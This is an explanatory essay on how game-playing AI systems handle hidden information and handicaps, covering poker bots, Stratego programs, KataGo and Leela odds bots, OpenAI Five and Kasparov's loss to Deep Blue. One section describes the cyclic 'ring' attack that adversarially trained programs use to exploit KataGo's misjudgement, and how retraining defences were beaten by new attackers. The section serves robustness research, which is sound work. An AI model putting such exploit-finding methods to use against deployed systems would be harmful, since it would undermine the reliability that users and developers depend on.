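*The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, analyzes the simplest case, a last bet between two players. The bettor knows whether their hand will win, but the caller doesn't. The pot contains *p*, and the bettor can bet *b*. The caller then either folds, which concedes the pot, or matches the bet, in which case the better hand takes everything.

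Let *x* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins *p* + *b* against a bluff and loses *b* against a winning hand, so on average it is worth

*x*(*p* + *b*) − (1 − *x*)*b*

Folding is worth zero. The caller is indifferent between the two when this expression is also zero, which gives

*x* = *b* / (*p* + 2*b*)

A third of pot-sized bets should be bluffs. For bets of 75% of the pot, the share is 30%, a figure Card Player magazine also gives. The caller can similarly calculate how often to fold. A bluff wins the pot, *p*, if the caller folds and loses the bet, *b*, otherwise, so bluffs break even on average if the caller folds *b*/(*p* + *b*) of the time. Against a pot-sized bet, that means folding half the time.

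*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* has an example in which the bettor holds the winning hand a quarter of the time and bets the size of the pot. To make a third of the bets bluffs, the bettor should bluff with one losing hand in six. With a pot of 100, the bettor's average winnings per hand are:

| Losing hands the bettor bluffs with | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
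| None | 25 | 50 |
| One in six | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Half | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| All | 100 | −25 |

A bettor who never bluffs makes only 25 once the caller has noticed, and one who bluffs half the time makes 12.5. At a rate of one in six, the bettor makes 37.5 whatever the caller does. Even knowing the exact rate and every past hand would not help the caller, because neither shows whether this particular bet is a bluff.

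### Why people find this hard

A mixed strategy means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. One difficulty for people is working out the probabilities. In Ferguson and Ferguson's model with two rounds of pot-sized bets, the same bettor should bluff with five of every twelve losing hands, then follow up with a second bet only two times in five. Real hands can have four rounds of betting, many possible bet sizes and an opponent whose own cards matter, and no one can calculate all that at the table.

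The choice must also be random. A player could use the second hand of a watch to bluff one time in six, but most people rely on what feels right, which a recent success or failure can easily influence. An opponent can exploit even a mild pattern. Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors repeats their last choice one time in five instead of one in three. After they play rock, their next choice is paper 40% of the time, scissors 40% and rock 20%. An opponent who plays scissors then wins twice as often as they lose.

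People also give information away through hesitation and mannerisms. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that a player can't allow for these "tells" without being aware of them. But physical tells don't explain why programs win, because players in computer poker signal only through their bets. Tuomas Sandholm, who developed Libratus and Pluribus with Noam Brown, says in *AI Holds the Better Hand*, in *Communications of the ACM*, that bluffing is "a mathematical phenomenon" that emerges from the algorithms, not a psychological one.

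### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Libratus plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which each player has two private cards and can bet any amount up to their whole stack. The game has about 10^161 decision points, too many to calculate a mixed strategy for each. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus first solved a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only certain bet sizes. Playing against itself, Libratus kept a running total of how much better each option would have done than the choices it made, and chose the options with higher totals more often.

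The average strategy from this process approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. At equilibrium in the bluffing example, the bettor bluffs with one losing hand in six and the caller calls half the time.

From the third of the four betting rounds onwards, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. If it had treated that part of the game in isolation, an opponent might have profited by steering hands into it. So it looked for improvements that would leave the opponent no better off than under the original strategy, whichever of the likely hands the opponent held.

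Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit of live calculation against the previous leading program, Baby Tartanian8. They scored the games in thousandths of a big blind, a compulsory bet at the start of each hand. The original strategy alone lost by 8 units a hand, with a margin of error of 15, while the version with live calculation won by 63, with a margin of error of 28.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this game and were playing for $200,000 in prize money. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and beat each of the four individually. If the hands are independent, a player only as good as the professionals would have had about a 0.02% chance of winning by at least this much.

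The professionals had 20 days to look for weaknesses. They were most likely to find one by using a bet size missing from the simplified game, because early in a hand Libratus rounded such bets to the nearest size in that game. Each night, Libratus chose sizes that its opponents had used often in the first betting round and that were far from any in the simplified game. It calculated responses to these bets and added the responses that were ready by morning. It also varied its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so that the professionals had to keep adapting.

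Libratus used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its own strategy to repair, but it mostly did not learn their habits and exploit them. The new responses were meant to work against anyone. The match had no comparison period without repairs, so it isn't clear how much they added to Libratus's winning margin.

### Pluribus and the six-player game

Pluribus plays the same kind of poker at a table of six. Before it acts, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could hold at that point and balances its bets across all of them. It then takes the action for the hand it has. This is the bluffing calculation on a much larger scale, and a person can do it only roughly.

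Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two ways, using a statistical technique to remove some of the luck from the results. In one test, a single copy played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (standard error 0.025, p-value 0.028). A program that only broke even would do this well about 3% of the time. In the other test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies, which won an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand (standard error 0.015, p-value 0.014).

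One of those two professionals was Chris Ferguson, co-author of *The Endgame in Poker*. He lost 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which could have been bad luck (p = 0.107). Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have limited his losses by folding in difficult, unfamiliar situations.

Both results favour Pluribus, but the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus. The theoretical support is weaker too. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows a Nash equilibrium can't lose on average if the rules favour neither side. This guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players.

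Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player follows a different one, the points will probably not be evenly spaced. The case for Pluribus at a table of six therefore rests on its results. It won at a fairly steady rate throughout the 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, which suggests that they didn't find a weakness to exploit.

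Pluribus needed little computing power. Learning a strategy through self-play took eight days on one server and cost about $144. During matches, it ran on two ordinary processors and still played about twice as fast as professionals usually do.

### Stratego and DeepNash

Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands, so a program can consider each one. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, then tries to capture the opponent's Flag. Players see where their opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. According to Physics Today, a player who knows more about the other side's pieces can have the advantage even with fewer pieces.

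*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which avoided listing possibilities by using neither search nor an explicit estimate of the hidden pieces. Through self-play, it learned to map the information available to it, including the last 40 moves, directly to a probability for each action. In such games, ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies, as when a player learns paper to beat rock and then scissors to beat paper. To prevent this, the researchers changed the rewards to penalize straying from a reference policy. Once training settled, they made the resulting policy the new reference and repeated the process to approach an equilibrium.

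DeepNash earned its top-three ranking on Gravon by winning 42 of 50 ranked games. Sokota and colleagues argue that this overstated its strength, because most players had already left the site and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

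### How Ataraxos works

Ataraxos, whose developers published their results in Nature in September 2026, has separate networks for arranging its pieces, moving them and guessing what the opponent's pieces are. The networks for arranging and moving learned together over 163 million games of self-play. Early in training, the researchers pulled both networks strongly towards random choices and allowed large changes to the policy, then reduced the pull and the size of the changes as training went on. When they weakened the pull too quickly, Ataraxos improved fast at first but became predictable and often easy to exploit.

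The guessing network, called a belief network, learned from games the finished system played against itself, where the true identity of every piece was available. It estimates the hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, to produce a complete arrangement that fits what has happened in the game. The Generals.io agent makes a simpler inference when it uses army and territory totals to judge what an unseen opponent is doing.

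To choose a move, Ataraxos generates many plausible arrangements and plays out each candidate move under them, using its move network to play both sides. In the match against Pim Niemeijer, it used 1,000 such continuations, each 40 moves deep. It averages the evaluations of the final positions and raises the probability of the moves that did well. It then picks its move at random according to the adjusted probabilities, so the choice remains hard to predict even after a search.

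Ataraxos had an Elo rating of 2218 with search and 2095 without it. When the researchers replaced the learned guesses with ones that assume the opponent moves at random, the rating with search fell to 2148. The learned guesses therefore accounted for about 70 points, more than half of the gain from search, though the 2218 and 2148 ratings each have a margin of error of about 40. The move network must also do some of the inference, since it responds to the history of the game even without search.

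When the researchers let the search depart freely from the move network's policy, the rating fell to 1733, far below the version with no search. The search had adapted to quirks in Ataraxos's own play that other opponents didn't share. A program can easily go wrong if it guesses what the opponent holds by assuming the opponent plays as it does.

Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million and played over thirty times as many training games. The two can't play each other because DeepNash's code no longer works. Ataraxos is only 123 points weaker without search and the belief network, its most obvious differences from DeepNash, so better training probably accounts for much of its advantage.

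### The match against Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. If the 16 decisive games in Ataraxos's 15–1 win over him had been independent, an equal player would have had less than a 0.03% chance of doing so well. They weren't independent, because Niemeijer could adapt and Ataraxos couldn't, but Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who also worked on DeepNash, considered Ataraxos's inability to adapt a large handicap. At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

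Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces harder to identify from their movements than a human's, and its starting arrangements less predictable. It drew a new arrangement at random for each game and surrounded its Flag with Bombs only about two thirds of the time. It used some common bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider too risky. It also seemed "preternaturally lucky", with the right pieces always in the right places. Its good guesses may have looked like luck because opponents couldn't see how it made them.

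These are impressions, and nobody has measured how predictable the human players were. The same players thought Ataraxos was better at defence, long-term positioning and converting small advantages, so not all of its lead came from handling hidden information. Speed may also have helped, since Ataraxos needed only about 1.3 seconds a move, while each player had a reserve of 15 minutes plus 3 seconds a move.

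Games of Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, give some idea of how much search and guessing help Ataraxos against a person. A version without either beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with three draws. The full version then beat him 31–14, with five draws, even though he had already had 50 games to study its style. The full version took 67% of the points, up from 55% for the earlier one, but 50 games with each is too few to be sure of the difference.

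### What a balanced strategy gives up

Even in two-player games, equilibrium play only guarantees not losing on average. In the bluffing example, the balanced bettor gains nothing extra from a caller who always folds or always calls. The bettor wins more only if the opponent makes mistakes that lose money against any sensible strategy, such as folding an unbeatable hand. Libratus and Ataraxos therefore won partly through accuracy, in games where people find accuracy especially hard. The games are too large to solve, so neither program follows an exact equilibrium, and both may have undiscovered weaknesses.

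A balanced strategy can also win less from weak opponents than one aimed at their mistakes. Against someone who always folds, the balanced bettor makes 37.5 a hand, while one who always bluffs makes 100. Card Player advises bluffing more against people who fold too much and less against those who call too much. Sandholm told Communications of the ACM that programs like his may not be "milking the most money" from weak players. For a similar reason, developers sometimes tune chess engines to take more risks against weaker opponents.

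But a bettor who always bluffs will lose 25 a hand if the opponent starts calling every time. To exploit an opponent, a program therefore has to recognise their habits quickly and detect when those habits change. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm wrote that existing methods needed too many hands to match people at this, except in small games. Pluribus played the same strategy against everyone.

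## When people still win: handicaps and blind spots

People can still beat a superhuman program when they receive a handicap or find a kind of position that the program evaluates incorrectly.

The head start a human needs to score 50% against a program measures the program's lead. It is more informative than a lopsided score on equal terms, because a program that wins every game might be 800 Elo points ahead or 2,000. The head start needed can change a great deal with the opponent, the time limit or the version of the program.

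### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He put two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point for moving second instead of the usual 7.5 or so. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, values this head start at 18 or 18.5 points.

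The time limits favoured Shin as well. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

KataGo began the first game with a strange, distant approach to one of Shin's stones. Shin played too defensively, then overcorrected and started a fight in the centre. Lee (2026) reports in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that he resigned after 245 moves.

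In the second game Shin chose the "flying knife", a long standard sequence that fills much of a corner and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. The sequence is complicated enough that even professionals make mistakes in it, but Shin had memorised the correct moves by studying with KataGo. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and for a while Shin thought he was losing. He survived the fight and won by 4.5 points after 4 hours and 50 minutes.

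Shin won the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves, without a major fight. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on Korean reports, he attacked at move 80, built a large framework from the top of the board to the centre and turned it into territory.

Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone head start. He has said that beating AI on even terms is impossible at present, according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. Some headlines left out the handicap, including that of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. That article also dates the first human win over KataGo to 21 July, although Shin had won the second game on 19 July. The headline of Seoul Shinmun's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) calls him the first human to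 break through KataGo's wall, though its summary mentions the handicap.

### Why Shin avoided fights

Shin had said before the third game that he would avoid fights and secure territory. That strategy suits any player who starts ahead, because fights make the result less predictable. Suppose Shin can expect to lose 12 of his 18.5 points to KataGo's better play. If quiet play keeps the loss within 5 points of that figure about two times in three, he has roughly a 10% chance of losing the whole lead. If fighting widens the range to 15 points, the chance rises to about a third, even though the average loss is the same.

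Shin was willing to give up points for a simpler game. Morse says that Shin made no clear mistakes in the third game and that most of the points he lost were deliberate concessions to settle parts of the board. A player with no head start doesn't have spare points to concede.

Fights also suit KataGo, perhaps because it judges positions better rather than because it calculates better. Morse thinks Shin was the better calculator in all three games. In his view, Shin can read out two complicated lines, one leaving him 7 points ahead and the other 9, but can't tell which is better. KataGo makes that comparison far more accurately. KataGo's main developer similarly thinks Go programs are furthest ahead of people in judgement. If they are right, a fight hurts the human because it forces many close comparisons, and each mistake can lose a point or two.

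People may also avoid fights out of fear. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when a program starts a fight or ignores a weak group, its opponent assumes the program already has an answer. But Shin would have had good reason to avoid fights even without fear.

### How large a lead the match measured

KataGo overcame Shin's whole 18.5-point head start in the first game. Subtracting his winning margins from the head start suggests that KataGo outplayed him by about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. Margins are more informative here than they were with AlphaGo, because KataGo considers points as well as the chance of winning.

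Moving first is worth roughly seven points, so the third game might suggest that Shin could hold KataGo to a close game if he moved first and gave no compensation. Morse raises this possibility but doubts it. With so small a lead, Shin would have had to take risks that he was able to avoid in July.

The match score is also weak evidence that two stones make an even match. FineArt, another Go program, gives professionals two stones in casual online games at a minute a move and wins about 90% of them, which implies an Elo lead of about 380 even after the handicap. If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game against KataGo, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time. With a 25% chance, he would do so about 16% of the time. The result does suggest that Shin did better than professionals usually do against FineArt.

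KataGo may have been playing below its full strength. Its developers trained a handicap mode by making a copy with more search play against a copy with less, and the copy with more search learned aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. Morse believes the organisers turned this mode down for the match, although KataGo's strange opening in the first game made him suspect at the time that it was on. Shin said afterwards that KataGo didn't take low-probability gambits when it was behind, which fits a program that chooses moves to work against the right replies.

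The sponsors plan to hold the match every year. In 2027 they may keep the two stones but turn on handicap mode and let KataGo search during Shin's turns. That would test the handicap better. If Shin then loses regularly, part of his success in July came from the settings.

Morse also estimates that a perfect player could gain at most one full stone, or about 14 points, against KataGo, and perhaps only 7 or 8 points. If that is right, and if Shin needs a handicap of about two stones against KataGo, then KataGo is closer to perfect play than the best human is to KataGo.

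### Leela without a knight, a rook or a queen

The chess equivalent is to remove one of the program's pieces. Leela's developers run several such "odds bots" on Lichess, and the bots had played more than a million games by December 2025. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Larry Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster who tunes the bots, reports on their three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Nakamura drew at queen odds and lost at knight and rook odds.

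Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that Nakamura won the first game of the knight match, then lost 13 of the next 15 and drew the other two. He had planned to play only three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. His score was still better than that of other players in the world's top 50, who had won none of their 80 games against the same version.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* covers slower games between the bots and 19 strong players on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. In the table, "3+2" means three minutes for each player plus two seconds a move, and "90+30" means 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

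| Leela's handicap | Time limit | Opponent | Games | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3+2 | World top 50 | 80 | 96% |
| Knight | 3+2 | Fabiano Caruana | 9 | 94% |
| Knight | 3+2 | Nakamura | 16 | 88% |
| Knight | 90+30 | Two Jerusalem players | 2 | 100% |
| Rook | Mostly 3+2 | World top 50 | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | 3+2 | Nakamura | 14 | 68% |
| Rook | 90+30 | Jerusalem players | 31 | 71% |
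| Two knights | 90+30 | Jerusalem players | 5 | 50% |
| Queen for knight | 3+0 or similar | Mostly international masters | about 300 | over 86% |
| Queen for knight | 3+1 | Felix Xie | 57 | 56% |
| Queen for knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | 34 | 41% |
| Queen | Bullet (very fast) | Nakamura | not given | 50% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the opponents differ and the developers kept improving the bots. The 59 games at rook odds probably include Nakamura's 14. He had the further advantage of moving first in eight of his games, whereas Leela normally moves first.

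Giving up a rook is a smaller handicap than the traditional piece values suggest. By the Elo formula, Leela outperformed Nakamura by about 340 points at knight odds and 130 at rook odds, so receiving rook odds instead of knight odds was worth about 210 points to him. Leela Chess Zero's estimates for classical (slow) chess give a similar difference. An international master rated about 2400 should break even at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. The traditional values of three pawns for a knight and five for a rook apply to endgames. At the start of a game, by Leela Chess Zero's estimate, a rook is worth only about a third more than a knight, and a queen about twice as much as a rook.

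### Tuning a program for an opponent who errs

An ordinary chess engine plays lost positions poorly. It looks for the opponent's best replies, and if it searches deeply enough, it finds that every move loses. It then picks the move that would hold out longest against perfect play, which may be easy for a person to beat.

Suppose an engine in a lost position has two moves to choose from. The first holds out for 60 turns against perfect play, but a grandmaster would still win 95% of the time. The second loses in ten turns, but only if the grandmaster finds the right reply, which happens 70% of the time. If the engine's search assumes perfect replies, it chooses the first move and saves 5% of these games instead of 30%.

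Leela's developers deal with this by limiting its search. Kaufman explains in a forum discussion, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), that the bot should look only a little further than its opponent can, so that it tries traps the opponent may miss. The limit was 800 positions a move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds, which takes about a second. The developers chose the limit by testing the bot against engines trained to play like grandmasters in fast games.

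The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin showed how much this depends on the opponent. He played the bot at knight odds with a classical time limit, and it did badly on the first day. He had more time to think than the opponent the developers had tuned it for, so he could see more. The developers then raised the bot's limit to 30,000 positions, and it outscored him by one game over the rest of the match. Kaufman concedes that this could have been luck. The bot lost only five of its next 1,700 or so games on Lichess, three of them because of technical failures, but most of the 1,700 were much faster than Benjamin's games.

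Uri Blass, a participant in the discussion, objected that a sound search should not get worse as it gets deeper. He said it should estimate how likely the opponent is to choose each reply and work out the average result. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had yet found a better method for odds games. Soon afterwards, the developers adopted a modification called search contempt, which partly does what Blass described. It limits how far the search can revise its prediction of the opponent's replies, so the search continues to allow for mistakes.

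The bots also avoid exchanging pieces. A player with eight pieces against nine is relatively better off than one with four against five, so each even exchange makes the missing piece matter more. Another forum user said this habit visibly frustrated Nakamura, and thought such trickiness would work well on people but probably not on other engines. Kaufman replied that it works on engines too, and that the bots do about as well against programs trained to imitate people as against people of the same strength. Those programs can't be intimidated, so the bots evidently don't need intimidation to win at these odds.

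An earlier experiment shows why the tuning matters. In the 2023 LessWrong post *When do "brains beat brawn" in chess?*, an amateur played Stockfish at various handicaps and beat it when it started without its queen. The extra queen helped make up for an enormous difference in skill, but so did the engine's poor preparation, because Stockfish plays as if its opponent will reply perfectly. By late 2025, a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even at blitz against the Leela bot designed to play without a queen.

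### Why longer games help the human

Extra time helps the person but not the bot, whose search limit stays the same. In Jerusalem, Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, while its opponents had an hour and a half each. At rook odds, it performed like a player rated 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz games against top-50 players.

The gap of almost 600 points roughly measures how much better people play against the bot with the extra time. The Leela Chess Zero project puts the usual difference between blitz and classical play at about 500 points and suggests that odds games widen it. But 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. If the Jerusalem field was 100 points stronger than its ratings, the gap would be about 490 points, no larger than the usual difference.

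Even at this slow pace, people had trouble winning with an extra rook. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by how much their moves reduce their chances of winning, and nobody in Jerusalem won with less than 97%. Some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. This doesn't quite prove that winning requires near-perfect play, because a player who keeps a large lead will almost always get a high score. The games are better evidence. Leela complicated the position and gradually reduced its disadvantage until its opponent made one serious error and the game became close, then usually won as the opponent made further small errors. The five people who beat it found ways to simplify into winning endgames, much as Shin did in Go.

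Small amounts of extra time also matter. People took more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela at queen-for-knight odds, so one extra second a move adds over 70 seconds to a three-minute allowance, or about 40% more time. Leela's performance rating was more than 100 points lower with the extra second, although most people who played at that speed had already practised at faster ones. Xiong, the only player to win the prize, had a losing record on his first day.

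The scores also understate how well Leela plays against weaker opponents. The developers configured each bot for an opponent who can score 50% at the given odds, so it accepts an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players tend to take the draw, while stronger ones play on. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was higher against the titled players, at 2417.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

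A handicap shows how far ahead a program is in the positions that ordinary games produce, but the program may still play very badly in positions that seldom arise. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained attacking programs to find such positions by playing against KataGo. Their best-known method is the cyclic attack.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The capture removes many stones and usually decides the game.

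The attackers played Go poorly, and Scientific American reports that human amateurs could beat them. So the attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats the best people, and amateurs beat the attackers. Elo ratings can't describe this circle because they put every player on a single scale.

People could also learn the method. Years before Shin's match, one of Wang's co-authors, the team's Go expert, practised the cyclic attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help or a head start. But the wins depended on knowing about one defect, and the same player would have had little chance in an ordinary game.

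### Why more search doesn't help

The attack works even when KataGo examines 10 million positions a move and the ring's capture may be only a few moves away. The policy and evaluation guide which moves the search explores, so if both treat the ring as safe, moves that would save it get few visits. Leela missed the forced checkmate in the puzzle mentioned earlier for much the same reason.

The mistake probably comes from how the network evaluates groups. It passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer. Around a ring, this information can travel back to where it started, so the network may count the same empty points more than once and overestimate how much room the group has. Wang and colleagues investigated this by comparing the network's internal activity on rings and on other groups, but the exact cause remains uncertain.

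Self-play helps explain why training didn't correct the error. If both copies of a program evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so games that would expose the mistake rarely occur, even over millions of games. Human players learn to count a ring's empty points like those of any other group, so this weakness looks very strange to them.

### How well the defences worked

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested this defense by training an existing attacker further against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The new attacker won 65% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. That win rate would put the attacker about 110 Elo points above KataGo, a superhuman program.

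In February 2024 KataGo's main developer added positions from that attack and another to its training. The researchers then trained a new attacker that built a larger, more oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. The attackers arranged the stones inside the ring differently, which makes little difference to the correct play and would not confuse a person. KataGo had evidently learned to recognise particular rings better than the general rule.

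The training did make attacks harder. Attackers won less often than the original attack had against an undefended KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues think the range of successful attacks may have narrowed. They also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a network with a different architecture, but newly trained attackers could still beat both.

After Shin's match in 2026, Morse said that the obvious attacks no longer work on KataGo. That may well be true for a person who tries the original ring, but it doesn't show that KataGo can withstand a newly trained attacker. In 2024, such attackers beat versions that had already been trained against attacks of this kind. Morse also expects that KataGo misjudges many other kinds of position, most of them harder for people to understand. Shin has pointed out some of its errors in commentaries on his own games, and volunteers collect positions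 it misreads so that the developers can train it on them.

Morse finds such attacks uninteresting because each one works only until the next round of training. That view is reasonable if the aim is to play good Go. For someone who has to rely on a program, it matters more that the developers learned about the ring attack only after someone had used it to win.

### OpenAI Five's losses

People can also find weaknesses by playing a program many times. OpenAI Five lost two games against professional players at The International, Dota 2's world championship, in August 2018. After a stronger version beat OG in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play it for four days. Berner and colleagues report that it lost 42 of 7,257 games, to 29 different teams.

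The ten consecutive wins by one team account for almost a quarter of those losses. Even a team with a 50% chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a plan that kept working against an opponent that did not learn from its defeats. Because OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate is an average over all challengers, a repeatable plan for beating it can barely lower that figure.

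OpenAI had also restricted the games to 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters. Everyone knew about this limit, so it wasn't a blind spot, but it affects the result in a similar way because OpenAI Five's record covers only the part of the game it had trained on.

Handicap games measure the size of a program's advantage, but they can miss its blind spots, the positions where that advantage disappears. Shin never tried to create a ring, so his games couldn't have shown whether KataGo still misjudges one. Even if the developers corrected that error completely, Shin would still need about as many handicap stones.

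## How human opponents react to a machine they cannot beat

People look for a program's blind spots only if they believe it has some. That belief is hard to observe, and the most direct evidence of it is what players say, usually after losing.

### What players say beat them

Fan Hui pointed to AlphaGo's steadiness. He had expected to win, and after losing the first game he fought more, but he lost the other four as well. In an interview that Scientific American reprinted from Nature, he said that people sometimes make very big mistakes because they are tired or want too much to win, while the program was "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall". He added that if nobody had told him it was a program, he might have thought it was a real person, a little strange but very strong.

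Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker* quotes Dong Kim, who did best of the four professionals against Libratus, as saying halfway through the match that it felt like playing "someone who was cheating, like it could see my cards", though he added that he wasn't accusing it of anything. Libratus sometimes responded to a raise by raising again with weak cards, which may have added to this feeling. Raising again often makes a bluffer fold, and since the bluffer never sees Libratus's cards, he may conclude that it saw through the bluff.

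Miu Hirano said that Ace moved so fast that it seemed to be waiting wherever she hit the ball. It also stopped before each stroke, so its movement gave no hint of where the ball would go. But she spoke most about psychology. When she is ahead against a person, she attacks more to break their spirit. When she is behind, she plays her usual game and hopes the opponent will get flustered by the chance of winning. Neither tactic works on Ace, because "even if it makes a mistake, it just resets".

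Garry Kasparov also intimidated his opponents. According to Science Friday's *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?*, he would put his watch back on his wrist when he considered a game won, and his rivals dreaded it. Such players lose an advantage against a machine, even if it doesn't intimidate them, because they cannot intimidate it.

Chessdom reports that Hikaru Nakamura said of his knight-odds games against Leela, "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all". He was complaining that he could not trust his own evaluation of the position. This suggests that the advantage was Leela's judgement, although missing a tactic a few moves earlier would feel much the same.

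Lee Sedol made his best-known remarks before his match, when he still expected to beat AlphaGo easily, so they can't show what unsettled him.

These accounts are weak evidence. They come from a handful of people, most of them speaking during or after a defeat, when praising the winner also excuses their own loss. Sony AI published Hirano's remarks on its own site. People also talk this way about human opponents. The former world chess champion Boris Spassky said that the question when playing Bobby Fischer was whether you survived. To show that machines are especially intimidating, researchers would need similar interviews with players who had lost as heavily to a human.

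### Kasparov against Deep Blue

The most detailed record of a champion losing his nerve against a machine is from Kasparov's rematch with Deep Blue in May 1997. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six again.

Kasparov won the first game against Deep Blue, which made an odd rook move just before resigning. Fifteen years later Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told the statistician Nate Silver that the program had been unable to choose a move and had picked one at random (Finley, Wired). In Boyd's (2015) summary, Silver argued that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence because he took it for a sign of superior intelligence. The engineers fixed the bug before the second game, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*.

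The bug is well documented, but its effect on Kasparov is doubtful. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), an eyewitness report by two computer scientists, describes him as exuberant after the first game and says the program had played just as he expected. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov calls the Deep Blue of that game a time-waster. Campbell told Silver only that the bug "may have" misled Kasparov, according to Coldewey's *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*. Some retellings also confuse two moves. Finley's article connects the bug with a grandmaster's praise for a refined move that defended "while ahead", but Deep Blue was losing the first game, and the praise fits a move in the second.

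In that game Kasparov chose a closed position, where programs were supposed to be weak. On move 37 Deep Blue could have sent its queen forward to win pawns. It moved a bishop to the centre instead, which left Kasparov without counterplay. He saw a human sense of danger in the move and thought that only the best players in the world could find it. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute it to ordinary search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, because its search had found that the queen move would give Kasparov good compensation for the pawns.

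Eight moves later, Deep Blue attacked Kasparov's queen with a rook, and he resigned. Overnight, chess players on the internet found that he could have drawn by moving his queen to e3, giving up a bishop and checking the white king repeatedly. A chess column in The Independent gave the main line and added that a computer had found a better try for White, pushing the pawn in front of the king, but that further analysis had found a reply that saved Black.

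Most analysts now accept that the position is a draw, but it has too many pieces for a tablebase to prove it. In one forum thread, a contributor who had collected the analysis accepted the draw after years of doubt, while another still insisted that White was winning. The draw was hard to see during the game. Schaeffer and Plaat put it slightly beyond the depth of Deep Blue's search.

In the same thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Leto quotes Kasparov's explanation from *Deep Thinking*. Kasparov had thought of giving the checks but dismissed the idea without working it out. Computers were good at long sequences of checks, and this one had passed up simple ways to protect its king, so he assumed it had already found the checks harmless. He added that he would "never have given up so pathetically against any human player".

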